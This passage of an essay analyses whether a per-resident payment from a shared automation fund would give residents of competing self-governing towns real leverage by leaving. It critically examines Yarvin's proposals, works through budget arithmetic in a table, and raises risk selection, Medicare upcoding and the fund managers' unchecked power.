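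This is Hirschman's firm without voice, and it depends on residents being worth more to the company than they cost. Yarvin saw this problem and asked what a profit-seeking state would do with people who could not support themselves. He joked about turning them into fuel, rejected the joke because nobody would want to live in such a city, and said he was looking for "a humane alternative to genocide". He suggested locking each of them in a cell for life, connected to a pleasant virtual world.

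Yarvin's reason for rejecting murder relies on what paying residents would think. If full automation meant that almost nobody could earn a living, most people would belong to the group he proposed to lock up, and the only customers left to offend would be those who owned property. He expected companies to respect the right to leave because people would avoid a state that did not. But no company, including those nearby, needs to attract people it expects to lose money on.

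His plan might still work for people with independent incomes. It might even work for everyone if each person brought the company a payment, wherever the money came from.

### A payment that follows the resident

Suppose that a group of self-governing towns shares a fund that owns machines. Each year the fund pays each town 10,000 for every resident, and the town decides how to spend the money. If a resident moves to another town in the group, her old town loses 10,000 a year, even if she has no job and owns nothing. The payment belongs to the town, so she cannot spend it as she could spend the income from her own shares, but a government cannot seize it from her either.

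A town receives 10,000 a year for each of its 1,000 residents, or 10 million in total. If 100 of them leave, it loses 1 million, minus what it saves by no longer serving them. The table shows the result for several costs of serving residents. The last column assumes that the town is considering a new fee of 500 a year per resident, which would cause the 100 to leave and raise 450,000 from the 900 who stayed.

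| Saved each year per person who leaves | Effect on the budget if 100 leave | Effect of a fee that makes them leave |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Loses 800,000 | Loses 350,000 |
| 4,000 | Loses 600,000 | Loses 150,000 |
| 6,000 | Loses 400,000 | Gains 50,000 |
| 10,000 | No change | Gains 450,000 |
| 12,000 | Gains 200,000 | Gains 650,000 |

If the town saves 4,000 or less on each person who leaves, the threat of 100 departures is enough to stop it from charging the fee. If it saves 6,000, it does slightly better by charging the fee and letting them go. Above 10,000, it would gain from their leaving even without the fee.

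When a few people leave, the school and clinic stay open, so the town may save much less than its average cost per resident. Suppose it has 1,000 residents, receives 10,000 for each and spends 9,000, leaving a surplus of 1 million. If it saved only 2,000 on each person who left, it would lose 8,000 per departure and be in deficit once more than 125 people had gone. If it had time to close buildings and save the full 9,000, each departure would cost it only 1,000. Residents therefore have the most leverage when they could leave faster than the town can cut its spending.

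The payment does not by itself make the town spend money on anyone. A town could provide 3,000 worth of services and keep the rest, as long as its residents had nowhere better to go. It comes under pressure to do more when a rival offers 5,000 worth of services and still makes a profit. With many such rivals, each has to offer a little more, until nearly the whole 10,000 goes to residents. A town then loses almost nothing when a resident leaves, but it also has almost nothing more to offer her. If there are only three towns, and they agree to keep services poor, the right to move between them does residents little good.

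People who are expensive to serve would do worst. A town that gets 10,000 for a disabled man and spends 30,000 on his care would save 20,000 a year if he moved, so it might let his care get worse until he left. The fund could pay more for people who need more, as the Netherlands does by giving health insurers extra money for customers who are likely to be ill. But then somebody would have to decide how needy each person is, and towns would have reason to exaggerate. Private insurers in the American Medicare programme get higher payments for sicker patients, and government auditors have repeatedly found that the insurers report more illness than medical records support.

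If a town receives 10,000 a year for each resident, it has a reason to stop residents from leaving. The fund would need to check that they were free to leave, perhaps by paying only for those who confirmed in private each year where they wanted to live. Otherwise a town might treat its residents as slave states treated the enslaved people who counted towards their seats in Congress.

The hardest problem is that residents who move put no financial pressure on whoever controls the fund. The fund pays a resident the same amount wherever in the group she lives, so it loses nothing when she moves between towns, and it saves 10,000 if she leaves the group. Its managers could cut the payment to 5,000, and nobody could avoid the cut by moving to another town. Residents could leave the group only if a country outside it would admit them without the payment. To protect the payment, they would need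 votes, courts or some other power over the managers.
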